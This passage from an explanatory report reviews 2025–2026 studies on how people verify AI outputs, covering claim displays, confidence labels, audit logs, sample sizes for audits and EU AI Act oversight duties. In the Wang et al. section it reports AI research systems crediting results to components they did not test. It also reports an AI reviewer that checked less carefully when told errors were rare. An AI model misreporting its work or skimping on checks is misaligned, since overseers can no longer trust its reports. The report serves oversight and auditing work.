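Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail*, a display that splits an answer and its source papers into claims. It shows which claims in the answer the papers support, which they don't, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. Twenty-six people in research roles at NASA each edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one and a display with ordinary source citations for the other.

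| Average score | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the original (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability of the display | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues take the similarity score as a measure of reliance:

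reliance = 1 − (word edits / length of the longer text)

This measure counts edits without checking whether they corrected errors. Someone who verified a text and found it correct would get the same score as someone who accepted it unread. The study shows that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but it can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find mistakes.

Time pressure may explain why behavior didn't change. The team asked participants to aim for 20 minutes per text, the system responded slowly, and over half of the participants mentioned time constraints in their comments. A caseworker with a queue of alarms would face similar pressure.

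Software also extracts the claims that such a display presents. In a separate test on biomedical abstracts, PaperTrail's software recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked, so a reviewer who relied on its list would have missed about one in eight.

### What a confidence label does to a reader

In the largest of the human experiments, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults who already used AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with no indicator, with source icons, with one of three kinds of confidence indicator, or with sources and wording that expressed high or low confidence. The team assigned high and low confidence at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

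Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, a randomly assigned high-confidence label raised the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Actual correctness had almost exactly the same small effect, also raising it from 3.62 to 3.77.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right, and the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust, which isn't surprising because they no longer needed an indicator to judge the answer. Trust fell by 1.42 points among those who learned that the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 among those who learned that it was right.

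Warren and colleagues interviewed eight other AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how well the answer matched its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. An office that displays a score of 0.60 should therefore explain how it calculated the score and say that the score isn't a probability.

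Showing confidence scores also doesn't seem to repair trust particularly well after a mistake. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third answer. Trust recovered equally slowly whether participants got confidence scores, an explanation of the system's abilities, or a way to give feedback and control the system.

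Warren and colleagues used static screenshots in their experiment and didn't ask anyone to act on an answer. None of these studies tested trained auditors working from a trust-score log, who might do better. But the results are a good reason for an office to measure how many planted errors its auditors find before it relies on their approval.

### Checking the record against its sources

A log can be internally consistent and still contain errors about its sources. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) introduces an AI system that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log of claims, questions and notes as it reads. Every strength or weakness in the finished review has to cite entries in this log. Two people checked 120 of these strengths and weaknesses from reviews of 30 papers.

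| Check | Passed |
|---|---|
| The cited log entries support the review point | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |
| The log entry matches the paper | 150 of 172 (87.2%) |
| The review point passes both checks | 101 of 120 (84.2%) |

An auditor who compared the reviews only with the log would have found two faulty points. Comparing the log with the papers as well brought the total to 19. In some cases, the system had copied a number from the wrong row or column of a table. In others, it had recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that the paper didn't give. An auditor can do a similar second check on the appeal answer by opening the saved pages instead of accepting the logged support verdicts.

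This audit covered only the points the system made, so it couldn't show what the reviews left out. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues used 115 papers that each contained one inserted logical error, and ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of these errors. In some cases the system had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review.

Missing records cause a different problem. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited four AI research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST, to check whether each claim matched its sources, the code the system ran and the results. For example, a system might propose adding a component to an existing forecasting model, test a complete replacement instead, and then credit the result to the added component.

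The first audit had a fixed budget and couldn't verify 198 of 706 records. GPT-6 Astra then searched for more evidence, including on the web. It found support for 135 of the 198 and a mismatch in 35, and left 28 unresolved. Most of the claims had looked doubtful only because the evidence for them wasn't accessible in the first audit.

People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 (70%) of the automated labels. Five of the six changes were from "unverifiable" to "supported", after reviewers recovered records of completed runs. The sixth was from "mismatch" to "supported", after they clarified what a claim had attributed to its source. Reviewers could look at evidence that the automated audit hadn't used, so the 70% doesn't measure how often people and software agree when given the same evidence.

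In the first audit, 7% of XCIENTIST's records were unverifiable, compared with 42 to 59% for the other three systems. This is encouraging for detailed record-keeping, but the systems made different claims, and the team was auditing its own product. The team also didn't test which part of XCIENTIST was responsible. An office's auditors should likewise have a "can't tell" label. If page D were missing from the appeal log, they couldn't confirm that the page gave 60 days, but that wouldn't show the answer was wrong.

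### Why auditors must check answers that raised no alarm

If the software had failed to recognize the copied pages, the score would have been 0.725 and the assistant would have sent "30 days". The log would have contained no alarm, correction or caseworker's note. A complaint might expose the error, but a claimant who believes she missed the deadline has little reason to complain. To find such errors systematically, auditors need to check a random sample of the answers that raised no alarm.

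Suppose they check *k* such answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^k. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of clean audits needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than *q*:

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

| Highest acceptable error rate | Audits needed with no errors | Audits needed with one error |
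|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The office has to choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow before the audit starts. If it kept adding answers until the result looked acceptable, the 95% confidence would no longer hold. If it allowed no errors, a good system would often fail. Even if only 0.5% of unflagged answers were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain at least one error 78% of the time, and the office couldn't confirm that the error rate was below its 1% limit.

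*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula to work out when a worker can stop checking an AI's drafts. In one example, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing that the rate is this low takes 352 clean audits.

These numbers hold only if auditors notice every error. If they noticed only 13 of every 24, as participants did with both displays in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the office would need 552 clean audits to support a 1% limit, not 299. Checking a deadline against an official page should be easier than judging an agent's research, but the office can measure how many errors its auditors notice by planting known errors in the sample.

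A reviewer who expects few errors may also check less carefully. In Lijo's model of checking, finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per task but add 33.5 minutes to the total time once someone has to deal with the missed errors. Believing errors are ten times more common than they are adds only about seven minutes.

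Lijo tested part of this prediction with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs. When given an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. That result doesn't directly apply to people, but Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels also influence people. A sensible precaution is to mix flagged and unflagged answers in the audit and hide the trust score until the auditor has recorded a verdict.

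### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires both logs and human oversight for high-risk systems. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention samples, trust scores or thresholds.

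Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Participants were confident when they missed errors, which suggests that an office can provide all the relevant information and still not achieve effective oversight.

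Neither duty applies yet. Both articles are in Chapter III of the Act, and an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed most of that chapter's obligations for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
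|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into products that EU safety legislation covers, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The original date for the first group was August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market may qualify for a grace period, so an operator needs to check the amended text as well as the date.

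The benefits office would normally be covered if its assistant recommends granting or withdrawing a benefit, because that would fall within the listed uses. An assistant that only answers questions about appeal deadlines would probably fall outside them.

Articles 19 and 26 of the 2024 text require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short for the appeal case, because a claimant might not learn until much later that she received the wrong deadline. The office should keep the samples, saved pages and scores for at least as long as she can challenge its decision.
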